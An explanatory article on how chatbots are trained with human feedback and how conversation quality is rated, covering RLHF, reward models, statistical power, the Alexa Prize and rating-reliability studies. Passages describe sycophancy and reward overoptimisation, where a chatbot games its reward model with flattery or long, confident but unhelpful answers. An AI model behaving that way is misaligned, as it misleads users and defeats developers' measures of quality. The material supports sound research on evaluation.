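# User ratings as a measure of conversation quality in chatbots trained on human feedback

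## How chatbots are trained on human feedback and how conversations are rated

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses on any subject and has no fixed task to check for completion. Developers train it largely on people's judgements of its replies, then collect more judgements to find out whether the training worked.

This double use arises because conversation has no set of correct replies to check against. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (Huang, Zhu and Gao, 2020) contrasts open-domain chatbots with a bot that books tickets. The booking bot should collect the necessary details and book the ticket in as few turns as possible, and a developer can count both. But if a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of Michael Jackson, hundreds of different replies would be plausible. People also disagree about what makes a reply good. *Report from the NSF Future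 Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) concludes that there is no universal definition of good dialogue, because the criteria change with the application and even with the individual user.

A person can say which of two replies is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that this judgement is weaker than a correct answer, because the chosen reply is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

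### From judgements to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that score highly on a reward derived from people's judgements or behaviour. The standard example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure.

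They began by hiring 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses. Training on these examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts, gave a model that could follow instructions reasonably well. The steps that make up RLHF proper came next:

1. *Collect judgements.* The contractors ranked several model responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts.
2. *Fit a reward model.* A reward model is a model that predicts which response people will prefer, or how they will react. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
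3. *Train the chatbot against the reward model.* The chatbot wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person judged anything at this stage, which is what makes the method affordable.
4. *Test on people.* Contractors compared the finished model with older ones on prompts from customers whose data had played no part in training.

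The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Contractors who had supplied no training data showed about the same preference, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it. But Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Customers supplied most of the prompts but did not judge the responses.

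RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes current practice as instruction training, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This last stage is of little help in training a chatbot to write a poem or chat about someone's day, so training for those tasks still relies on preferences.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score rA and response B has score rB, then

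P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. People would therefore be expected to choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. A reward of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and does not mean "good".

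A developer fits the model by adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so less probable choices change the scores more. Some versions add a term for noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference in scores by a number β, which is larger when people choose more erratically. With β at 2, the probability of choosing A in the example drops from 73% to 62%.

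### Who rates, what they rate, and how

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes the main forms a human judgement can take.

The person judging may be a user, a paid rater or a bystander. Users rate their own conversations. Their judgements are relevant because they talk for their own reasons, but other researchers can rarely repeat an experiment that depends on a live product. Paid raters are easier to find and instruct, but their conversations are somewhat artificial. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, they played an assigned character, opened with "Hi!" and stopped after six messages. Bystanders read transcripts of other people's conversations, which lets researchers reuse old ones, though a conversation may be harder to rate for someone who wasn't part of it.

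Some evidence suggests that the choice of rater affects the ratings. Huang and colleagues report that in the second Conversational Intelligence Challenge, a chatbot competition, paid workers tended to rate the models higher than unpaid volunteers did. But the volunteers also had fewer long and consistent conversations, so the paid workers may have been more generous or may have had better conversations to rate.

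User ratings come by definition from the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert relays a question from the RLHF researcher John Schulman, who asked whether that person should also judge the responses. The worry is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A different rater would have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

Raters can judge single replies or whole conversations. Judging each reply shows where a conversation went wrong, while judging the whole conversation can capture faults that no single reply reveals, such as repetition and self-contradiction. In Smith and colleagues' data, raters' final scores were more closely related to their judgements of later replies than of early ones, which suggests that people give more weight to what they remember best.

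As for form, the commonest are these:

- A Likert scale, meaning a scale of ordered points, often one to five or one to seven. Star ratings work the same way.
- A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply.
- A pairwise comparison, in which the person says which of two responses or conversations is better.

Some rating systems combine comparisons with scales. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters compared two responses on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for a tie. The developers then reduced each rating to a simple choice for training, as Lambert notes, which discarded the strength of the preference.

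A weakness of rating scales is that people use them differently. Smith and colleagues found that their scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available, so they had to test all their models at the same time. Asking people to compare two chatbots avoids this problem, but does not show when both are poor. Experiments, including those by Smith and colleagues, have not found a rating format that is best for every pair of models.

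### Live evaluation, offline metrics and engagement

Live evaluation, which measures a system on people who are talking to it, takes time and money, so developers also use offline metrics. These are scores that developers compute without new live users, from stored conversations, reference answers, a reward model or another language model. They range from counts of words shared with a reference answer to scores or comparisons from language-model judges, which are models prompted to evaluate responses. Offline metrics are fast and repeatable, whereas Mehri and colleagues note that the same person may score the same kind of reply differently depending on mood. But an offline metric is useful only to the extent that it matches human judgments, and developers need live data to establish that match.

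Live evaluation can measure engagement, which is how much and how often people use a chatbot, without asking them anything. The measures include conversation length, active days and return visits. Smith and colleagues describe such figures as a proxy for how interesting a chatbot is. On this view, a long conversation is evidence of quality, though possibly misleading evidence, since a user may also keep typing because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding. Huang and colleagues instead treat long-term engagement as the goal of an open-domain chatbot, which makes length and return visits close to what quality means.

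Implicit feedback falls between ratings and engagement, and is evidence of users' satisfaction inferred from their behaviour. Lambert's examples are a user who asks for a new response, closes the tab or writes an angry message. Every user provides such evidence, including the many who never press a rating button, but it is hard to interpret. A user may close the tab in disgust or because the chatbot fully answered their question.

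### A/B tests and sampling noise

To compare two versions of a chatbot on live users, developers run an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to one of the versions and compares the outcomes. Random assignment keeps differences between the people who use the chatbot on different days from skewing the comparison, because both versions get users from the same population at the same time. One version may still get more cheerful users by chance, and with few ratings this can easily hide a real difference between the versions.

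*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), a paper on machine translation, explains that whether there are enough judgements to compare systems depends on the true difference between the systems, how much individual judgements vary and the number of judgements. Anyone who knows two of these quantities can work out the third.

Take two chatbots that users rate from one to five, and suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 1.5 points. Each chatbot receives 40 ratings. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error, its typical chance variation, of

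1.5 × √(2/40) = 0.335 points

Two conventions complete the calculation. A significance level of 5% means accepting a one-in-twenty risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and it requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that does exist. To reach the customary 80%, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The smallest difference that the test can reliably reveal is therefore

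(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.335 = 0.94 points

That is almost a whole star. If one chatbot were truly half a star better, which most developers would consider a large improvement, this test would detect the difference only about one time in three.

The same formula turned round gives the number of ratings needed for a chosen difference. For 0.1 points it is

2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 0.1)² = 2 × 42² = 3,528

or about 3,500 ratings for each chatbot. Because the difference enters as a square, halving it quadruples the requirement. A smaller spread helps: Smith and colleagues' paid raters had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.3 on a five-point scale, and at 1.0 the requirement falls to about 1,570. Published planning figures agree with the formula. *Mind the Style*, a 2026 chatbot experiment, put the requirement at about 64 people per group for a difference of half a standard deviation, and the formula gives 63.

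The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between chatbots. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of judgements needed for 90% power, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin over 50%. If people prefer one chatbot 56% of the time, the margin is 0.06 and the test needs about 731 judgements, not counting ties. Lee concludes that an inconclusive test often means there were too few judgements, and is not evidence that the two models are equally good.

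Small tests that find a significant difference also tend to exaggerate it. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) imagine two dialogue systems, the second of which is preferred by 65% of all people. A sample of 100 people would show a significant difference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a significant result in favour of the second system requires at least 18 votes, or 72%, so every such result overstates the true figure of 65%. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature will overstate it too.

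The calculations assume that ratings are independent. A hundred ratings from one person carry much less information than a hundred from different people. Collecting more ratings also doesn't correct bias. If only delighted or furious users rate their conversations, a million ratings will measure those users' opinions very precisely but still leave out everyone else's.

### Overoptimisation

More data can solve the problem of noise, but training on ratings creates another problem, which Goodhart's law describes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF this is called overoptimisation. The model is trained so hard on a stand-in for quality that its score on the stand-in rises while quality stalls or falls.

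Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models while tracking both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

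For one simple method, in which the chatbot writes many responses and the reward model picks the best, the gold reward followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's output has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the noise term above.) The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the gain falls to zero, although the smaller model's score is still rising.

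Random noise is part of the explanation. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. A response that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average, because high scores partly reflect errors that happened to raise them. The reward model therefore overestimates the quality of high-scoring responses, but Gao and colleagues point out that this noise alone could never make true quality fall. The fall requires a more serious problem, such as a kind of response that the reward model consistently overrates. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

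Collecting more comparisons delays this problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the chatbot is allowed to move far enough from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

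Both experiments used a model in place of human raters, so they measure only how far a reward model departs from the judgements it imitates. With real users, those judgements are themselves an imperfect measure of conversation quality. If users rate flattery highly, training with a perfectly accurate reward model will make the chatbot flatter them, and the same kind of ratings from the same users will improve. To detect this failure, a developer has to measure something other than the training target, such as ratings from a different group, answers to a different question or users' behaviour over the following weeks.

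## The Alexa Prize: one-to-five ratings from the public

The Alexa Prize was a competition in which university teams built open-domain chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon announced it in 2016 and opened the first chatbots to the public in May 2017. The goal was a chatbot that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5. The competition gave researchers a larger audience than a laboratory could recruit. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 40,000 hours of conversation in the first year.

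A user reached a chatbot by saying "Alexa, let's chat". After a short introduction, Alexa connected the user to one of the chatbots at random (there were 15 in 2017) without revealing which team had built it. The user could leave at any time by saying "stop", and Alexa then asked for a spoken rating from one to five stars and any comments. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives the question as "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" ("socialbot" was Amazon's word for these chatbots). Taken literally, the question is about a future conversation, so someone who enjoyed the chat but didn't want another could honestly give a low score. Many users answered with fractions such as "three and a half", and Amazon changed its software to accept them.

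In 2017 users started more than a million conversations and left hundreds of thousands of ratings. Amazon sent more users to the better-rated chatbots, except during the semifinals, when each chatbot received an equal share. Two of the three finalists in 2017 qualified on user ratings alone. In the third competition, the top three qualified that way, according to Amazon's *Announcing the Alexa Prize SGC3 Finalist Teams*.

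Some teams soon found ways to raise their scores without improving the conversation. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes two jumps in conversation length during 2017, when teams added games and quizzes to get longer conversations and higher ratings. Amazon told the teams to remove the games and quizzes both times, and banned them in 2018.

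### How the scores moved

By the end of the 2017 semifinals, the 15 chatbots had an average rating of 2.87. The three finalists improved from 2.77 at launch to 3.45 in November. Khatri and colleagues report that the average reached 3.61 in 2018. Later figures are no higher. Stanford University's chatbot averaged 3.6 in the third competition, according to the team's paper, *Neural Generation Meets Real People*. In the fifth, Amazon gave teams access to a 20-billion-parameter language model, and *Advancing open domain dialog* reports that any chatbot's best seven-day average was 3.50.

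These averages cover different groups of chatbots, so they show only roughly how ratings changed. They also don't show that the chatbots stopped improving, because users may have come to expect more. Amazon tested this possibility in 2018 by sending a small share of users to the previous year's winner, with its information updated. All the 2018 finalists scored higher than the old winner, the best of them by more than 5%. Since the same public rated old and new chatbots over the same period, this is better evidence of progress than the rise in the yearly average. Without a similar comparison, the flat scores of later years could reflect better chatbots, more demanding users or both.

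Judges gave the scores in the finals, so these are a separate measure from the public's ratings. In 2018 one person talked to the chatbot while three judges listened, and the conversation ended when two of the three wanted it to. Judges could be harsher than the public. In the third competition they gave Stanford's chatbot 3.17, while users gave it 3.6. The winner, from Emory University, scored 3.81. No chatbot had yet reached the goal of 4, according to the trade-press report *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*.

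### MILABOT: testing training methods on live users

A team from Montreal used the 2017 competition to find out which kinds of training raised user ratings. Its chatbot, MILABOT, is the subject of Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*. MILABOT chose each reply in three steps:

1. *Propose.* Up to 22 separate programs, called response models, each suggested a reply. Some filled in templates, some looked up facts or retrieved old internet comments, and some were neural networks that wrote new text. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the suggestions included a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, but also "bye doggie".
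2. *Check for a fixed answer.* Certain questions, such as the chatbot's name, had a reply that always took priority.
3. *Select.* In all other cases a selection policy scored the suggestions and chose one. The learned policies used a neural network that took in 1,458 features of the conversation and the suggested reply.

The team varied only the selection policy, and had two sources of human judgement with which to train it. Paid raters supplied about 200,000 labels, each scoring the appropriateness of a single reply from one to five. These labels did not measure satisfaction with the whole conversation. Raters were also too generous to generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated, so the team lowered some of the labels by hand. Users' scores did measure satisfaction with the whole conversation, but they were noisy, and the team had only 4,340 conversations with such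 scores.

The team trained five policies on these judgements and compared them with a sixth that followed fixed rules:

- *Fixed rules* used a factual answer if one was available and otherwise a template.
- *Paid labels* chose the reply that paid raters would probably score highest.
- *Predicted user scores* started from the paid-labels policy and adjusted it with a reward model that predicted the user's final score.
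- *REINFORCE with real scores* used a reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, to make replies from highly rated conversations more likely. It divided the user's score equally among the replies, but gave nothing to a reply that provoked a negative comment.
- *REINFORCE with predicted scores* used the reward model's predictions instead.
- *Q-learning in simulation* practised on simulated conversations assembled from recorded ones. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each choice. Its rewards came from a model of the paid labels, so it never trained on user scores.

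From 29 July to 6 August 2017, the team ran an A/B test of all six policies, with about 200 user ratings for each. The team counted only each user's first rating, since people who return are likely to be those who enjoyed the chatbot. The table shows the live user scores, with 95% confidence intervals, and the offline estimates of these scores that the team calculated beforehand from recorded conversations.

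| Selection policy | Offline estimate | Live user score | Average length in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | none | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 |
| Paid labels | 2.06 | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 |
| Predicted user scores | 0.94 | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 |
| REINFORCE with real scores | 2.45 | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 |
| REINFORCE with predicted scores | 1.29 | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 |
| Q-learning in simulation | 2.08 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 |

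Serban and colleagues call Q-learning significantly better than every other policy. But they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and is easier to pass. The usual two-tailed test gives a weaker result. The margin of error for the difference between Q-learning and REINFORCE with real scores is

√(0.20² + 0.21²) = 0.29 points

and the difference itself is also 0.29, so it falls right on the threshold. The lead over fixed rules is the same size and falls just short. Q-learning's lead exceeds the margin clearly for the paid-labels policy (0.35 points) and the predicted-user-scores policy (0.41), but only barely for REINFORCE with predicted scores. Testing one policy against five others also gives chance five opportunities to produce a difference. After a standard correction for this, only the lead over the predicted-user-scores policy remains significant.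 The other five policies lie within 0.12 points of each other, far too close for 200 ratings each to separate.

The team then tested the two most promising policies again. From 6 to 15 August, REINFORCE with real scores averaged 3.06 ± 0.12 and Q-learning 2.92 ± 0.12. From 15 to 21 August, REINFORCE averaged 3.03 ± 0.18 and Q-learning 3.06 ± 0.17. Both differences could be due to chance. Serban and colleagues give inconsistent numbers of ratings for the earlier of these two tests, but the width of the intervals suggests about 600 for each policy. That also fits the total of roughly 3,000 scores in *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), a later paper on the same experiments. Combining all three tests, with more weight on the more precise ones, puts REINFORCE ahead by about 0.01 points with a margin of error of 0.13, so the experiments give no reason to prefer either policy.

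Serban and colleagues suggest that the results changed because the users were different. Q-learning chose more specific and riskier replies, which may have appealed more to the children who used Alexa during the summer holidays than to adults with higher expectations. The swing between the first two tests was 0.43 points, more than chance alone would usually produce, so the change in users may explain part of it. Luck probably explains some of it too, since Q-learning's score in the first test was the highest of six noisy scores.

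The offline estimates predicted user ratings poorly. They put REINFORCE with real scores well ahead of Q-learning, and one estimate, 0.94, was below the lowest rating a user could give. Serban and colleagues had warned that the estimates were biased and that they had trained this REINFORCE policy to maximise the same quantity they were estimating. Paid labels predicted user ratings little better. On replies that the paid raters had scored, the paid-labels policy averaged 2.63 and the fixed rules 2.25 (each ±0.04). Users did not share this preference, giving the paid-labels policy 2.80 and the fixed rules 2.86.

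### Why one rating says little about one conversation

Venkatesh and colleagues report that ratings in the 2017 competition had a standard deviation of 1.5. If users had chosen whole numbers from one to five at random, it would have been 1.41. Some of the spread reflects real differences between conversations, but much of it comes from differences between users and the conditions in which they rated.

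Alexa users had no training in rating conversations and nothing to gain from doing it carefully. Some wanted accurate answers and others wanted a friendly listener. One user might give five stars to a funny chatbot that another found ignorant. A score also might not reflect the user's own preferences. In five studies, Amazon asked people to rate three chatbots each, and they often gave several the same score despite having a definite order of preference.

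The circumstances of the conversation added more noise. A single misunderstanding at the end could ruin the score of an otherwise good conversation. Several people might take turns speaking to the device. Most of the MILABOT conversations contained several speech recognition errors, and users in the worst affected conversations were clearly frustrated, according to Serban and colleagues. But the correlation between the software's confidence in its transcription and the user's score was only 0.05 to 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. This suggests that recognition errors explain very little of the overall variation in scores, although confidence is an imperfect measure of errors.

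Users could also close the application without rating the conversation. Serban and colleagues suspect that those who did were often dissatisfied or had wanted something else, such as a game. If so, the published averages are biased upwards.

Together these influences make individual ratings very hard to predict. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations, using features such as the words spoken, length and response time. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual ratings, so they accounted for about 12% of the variation. The predictions of MILABOT's reward model, which was trained on far less data, had a correlation of 0.19.

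### Ratings, conversation length and expert annotation

Averages for whole chatbots were much easier to predict, because the quirks of individual ratings largely cancel out. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average of 10,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.015 points.

Venkatesh and colleagues compared each chatbot's average user rating with other measures of its conversations. Chatbots with longer median conversations tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.81. Annotators also marked hundreds of thousands of exchanges for incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies, and chatbots with a larger share of these tended to get lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.88. The size of a chatbot's topical vocabulary had almost no relationship with its rating. Amazon also combined its measures into one score, but that score's correlation with user ratings was only 0.66,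 so the share of bad replies alone was a better guide. All these figures are approximate because there were so few chatbots to compare.

The link with length is weaker than 0.81 suggests, because it holds across chatbots but not necessarily across conversations with the same chatbot. Serban and colleagues grouped the ratings from their first A/B test by conversation length. Averaged over the six policies, ratings were 3.08 for conversations of fewer than 10 messages, 2.59 for 10 to 19, 2.73 for 20 to 39 and 3.12 for 40 or more. Each policy had only 30 to 70 ratings per group, but all six scored higher in the shortest conversations than in those of 10 to 19 messages. Perhaps some people had a pleasant brief exchange and left satisfied, while others kept going for a while in the hope of improvement. A developer who used length in place of ratings, or trained a chatbot to prolong conversations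 as Chai and Meta later did, would overlook the satisfied users who left early.

Other groups of raters ranked the chatbots much as the public did but gave them lower scores. Amazon recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate how engaging conversations were. Their average rating was 2.4, compared with 3.0 for all users, but the two groups' average ratings for each chatbot had a correlation of 0.93. People who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice gave an average of 2.8. An average rating of 3 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but a ranking based on many ratings is fairly stable.

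### Cleaning the ratings

A developer can't tell from a ranking of chatbots which conversations went badly. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, tried to identify those conversations from noisy ratings. They used 3,608 conversations about films between Alexa users and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the Alexa Prize in 2018. All the conversations were ten turns long, so length could not explain the differences in rating. Users gave 44% of the conversations five stars and 11% one star. An expert who read 50 of the five-star conversations gave 27 of them four stars or fewer.

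For a more consistent standard, two researchers read about 400 pairs of conversations and judged which one would make them more likely to return as users. They agreed closely with each other, but their choice contradicted the users' ratings in about a third of the pairs. When the users' scores differed by one star, the researchers preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the scores differed by four stars, this fell to 16%. The two conversations in a pair generally came from different users, so one person could easily have had a worse experience but given it four stars where another gave three.

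Liang and colleagues then trained a model to make the same comparisons, which they called CMADE. The method has three stages:

1. *Learn what a normal conversation looks like.* The team made fake conversations by replacing one message in a real one with a random message from elsewhere. They trained a language model, BERT, to tell real from fake. This required no ratings, and gave the model a way to represent each conversation as a set of numbers in which similar conversations lie close together.
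2. *Smooth the ratings and learn to compare.* They replaced each conversation's rating with the average rating of its 50 nearest neighbours. They then trained the model to predict which of two conversations had the higher smoothed rating. It does so with the Bradley-Terry formula, as reward models do.
3. *Remove suspect ratings.* For each conversation they calculated a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that measures how much each member contributes to a group's result. Here the result was how well the ratings predicted the researchers' choices in 200 of the pairs. The team removed conversations whose ratings made the predictions worse, then trained the model further on the original ratings of the rest.

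The finished model's choices matched the researchers' labels on 89.2% of 203 other pairs, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A version trained to compare conversations directly on the raw ratings reached 73.0%, and adding the 200 labelled pairs to its training data raised this only to 74.9%. The first two stages reached 83.7%, so most of the gain came before the team removed any ratings. Removing ratings added 5.5 points, or 11 more correct pairs.

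The 89.2% measures the model's agreement with two researchers, one of whom had worked on an Alexa Prize team for more than a year, so it does not show that the model predicts what users would prefer. Liang and colleagues also discarded the pairs that the researchers could not decide between, which makes the test easier than judging randomly chosen pairs of conversations.

This choice of standard determines what the method treats as noise. One of the five-star ratings it flagged came from a conversation in which the chatbot twice failed to recognise the Harry Potter films, changed the subject to superheroes and then misheard the user again. The user ended with "stop i gotta go". The user may have given five stars by mistake or out of politeness, or may have enjoyed the attempt. The method cannot distinguish these cases, because it removes ratings that don't help predict the researchers' choices.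 Smoothing has a similar effect because it assumes that similar conversations give people similar experiences. If children love a style of conversation that adults dislike, smoothing replaces both groups' ratings with something in between.

Cleaning the ratings has therefore probably removed some real disagreement along with the errors, and the published results do not show how much. Researchers could find out by asking the same users to rate again, since a careless score should change while a sincere but unusual preference should persist. They could also check whether the cleaned scores are better than the raw ratings at predicting who returns to the chatbot. This second test would also fit the original question, which asked users how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again.

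## Experiments comparing ways of asking people to rate a chatbot

Alexa users all answered the same question, so we can't tell how much of the noise in their ratings came from the question. Other researchers have studied this by asking people different questions about the same chatbots.

These experiments test whether a rating method is *reliable* and *valid*. A method is reliable if a second rater, or a second run of the whole experiment, gives the same result. It is valid if it measures what matters, such as whether people enjoy the conversation. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, if all raters give higher marks to longer replies, their ratings will agree closely but measure only length.

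### One chatbot or two, one reply or a whole conversation

Smith and colleagues had paid raters judge the same four chatbots in five ways:

- *One chatbot, each reply.* The rater talks to a chatbot and marks each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or as none of these.
- *One chatbot, whole conversation.* At the end, the same rater scores the chatbot from one to five.
- *Two chatbots, each reply.* Two chatbots answer every message. The rater picks the better reply, and the conversation continues from there.
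- *Two chatbots, whole conversations.* The rater reads two finished conversations and picks the better chatbot.
- *Two chatbots, self-chat.* The rater does the same with conversations that each chatbot had with itself.

The chatbots were four versions of BlenderBot, from Facebook's research laboratory. The full version had 2.7 billion parameters, extra training on dialogue and a minimum reply length. The other three each differed from it in one main respect. The table shows how often the full version won when raters were asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation.

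| Method | Against no minimum length | Against 90 million parameters | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot, each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One chatbot, whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Two chatbots, each reply | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Two chatbots, whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Two chatbots, self-chat | 82% | 55% | 66% |

For the methods in which people rated one chatbot at a time, Smith and colleagues drew ratings of each chatbot at random and counted how often the full version scored higher. The figures for single replies leave out the opening of the conversation and count which chatbot won each conversation. Counting by conversation widens the gaps. For example, winning 93% of conversations corresponds to winning 82% of individual replies.

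No method came first in all three columns, probably because each difference between chatbots is easiest to notice in a different setting. Length is obvious when two replies or conversations appear side by side, but a rater who sees only one chatbot has nothing to compare it with. A chatbot with no dialogue training often writes replies that don't fit the conversation, and a rater notices this most easily in the middle of that conversation, with a better reply to choose from. The effect of size is subtle and may only emerge over a whole conversation. These explanations fit the results, but Smith and colleagues tested only three pairs of chatbots and caution that many more would be needed to confirm them.

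The methods with two chatbots took about six hours of raters' time for each pair and question. The methods with one chatbot took 4.4 hours per chatbot, or nearly nine per pair, but that time covered both methods and all three questions (about preference, humanness and interest). Raters made about 54 whole-conversation comparisons an hour. At that rate, detecting a win rate of 77% with 80% power would take about half an hour, and detecting one of 56% would take about ten hours, not counting the time to train the raters.

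Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to chance. Scoring whole conversations gave the highest win rate against the smaller chatbot, but that win rate came from average scores of 4.19 and 3.97, with about 68 ratings each. The difference is only 1.6 standard errors, even with the smallest standard deviation that Smith and colleagues report, 0.8. The same raters gave clearly different averages, 4.49 and 3.94, for how human the chatbots seemed, so the choice of question can matter as much as the choice of method.

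To test reliability, Smith and colleagues divided the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes' work and measured how much the win rates varied between blocks. The standard deviation was 8 to 11 percentage points when raters chose between two replies and 14 to 16 when they scored whole conversations. Scoring whole conversations was less reliable largely because it produces fewer ratings in 45 minutes.

Smith and colleagues expected the full version to be best, and considered a method better the more strongly its ratings favoured that version. This measures a method's sensitivity, its ability to detect a difference, but not its validity. A difference that raters notice side by side may not matter to users, who normally see one reply at a time. Raters strongly preferred longer replies in side-by-side comparisons but only weakly when they saw one chatbot, and the experiment cannot show which result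 better predicts how users would feel.

### Getting the same ranking twice

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) tested reliability by running a whole experiment twice. For each run they recruited about 250 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker talked to six chatbots about topics they chose, sent each chatbot at least ten messages and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. The workers marked their agreement with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, labelled only at the ends.

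Ji and colleagues made one of the six chatbots deliberately bad to detect careless workers. It gave random replies from old conversations, with some of the words replaced by words from elsewhere. If a worker did not rate this chatbot significantly lower than the other five, they discarded all of that worker's ratings. This check requires no correct answers and no agreement with other workers, and it catches people who give everything high marks. It removed 31% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The removed workers agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, so most of them were probably careless. Some may have been sincere, since a careful worker who was given mostly poor chatbots might also have seen little difference.

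Ji and colleagues then standardised the remaining ratings, to correct for some workers being harsher than others. They subtracted the worker's average rating from each rating and divided the result by the standard deviation of that worker's ratings:

standardised rating = (rating − worker's average) / worker's standard deviation

Suppose a harsh rater and a lenient rater each talk to three chatbots, and only two of the chatbots are the same:

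| | Chatbot P | Chatbot Q | Chatbot R | Chatbot S | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | 30 | 10 |
| Lenient rater | 60 | 80 | – | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Harsh rater, standardised | −1 | 0 | +1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Lenient rater, standardised | −1 | 0 | – | +1 | 0 | 1 |

S got a raw rating of 100 and R got 40, but S happened to get the lenient rater. Each chatbot was rated one standard deviation above its rater's average, so their standardised ratings are equal.

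The correction is valid only if the raters had conversations of similar quality on average. If the rater who seems lenient had better conversations, standardisation removes a real difference. It also requires several ratings from each person. Ji and colleagues had 42 from each worker who completed the task, but a typical product user who rates only one conversation has no average to subtract.

Raters can differ far more than in this example. When annotators in *Useless but Safe?* (2026) judged whether user messages in multi-turn conversations sounded natural, one said 12% of the messages did and another said all of them did.

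After these corrections, the average scores of Ji and colleagues' ten chatbots had a correlation of 0.969 between the two runs. Standardisation contributed little, since the raw scores had a correlation of 0.959. With hundreds of ratings per chatbot, harsh and lenient ratings had already largely cancelled out.

The correlation of 0.969 is also high in large part because of the choice of chatbots. Four of the ten were clearly worse than the rest, and any sensible method would put them at the bottom both times. Among the six best, the correlation between the published scores is 0.82. The best chatbot came first in both runs, but the one that came sixth in the first run came fourth in the second. Tests for significant differences between pairs of chatbots agreed across the two runs 82% of the time. A developer choosing between two good versions of a chatbot should therefore expect less reliability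 than a correlation of 0.969 would imply.

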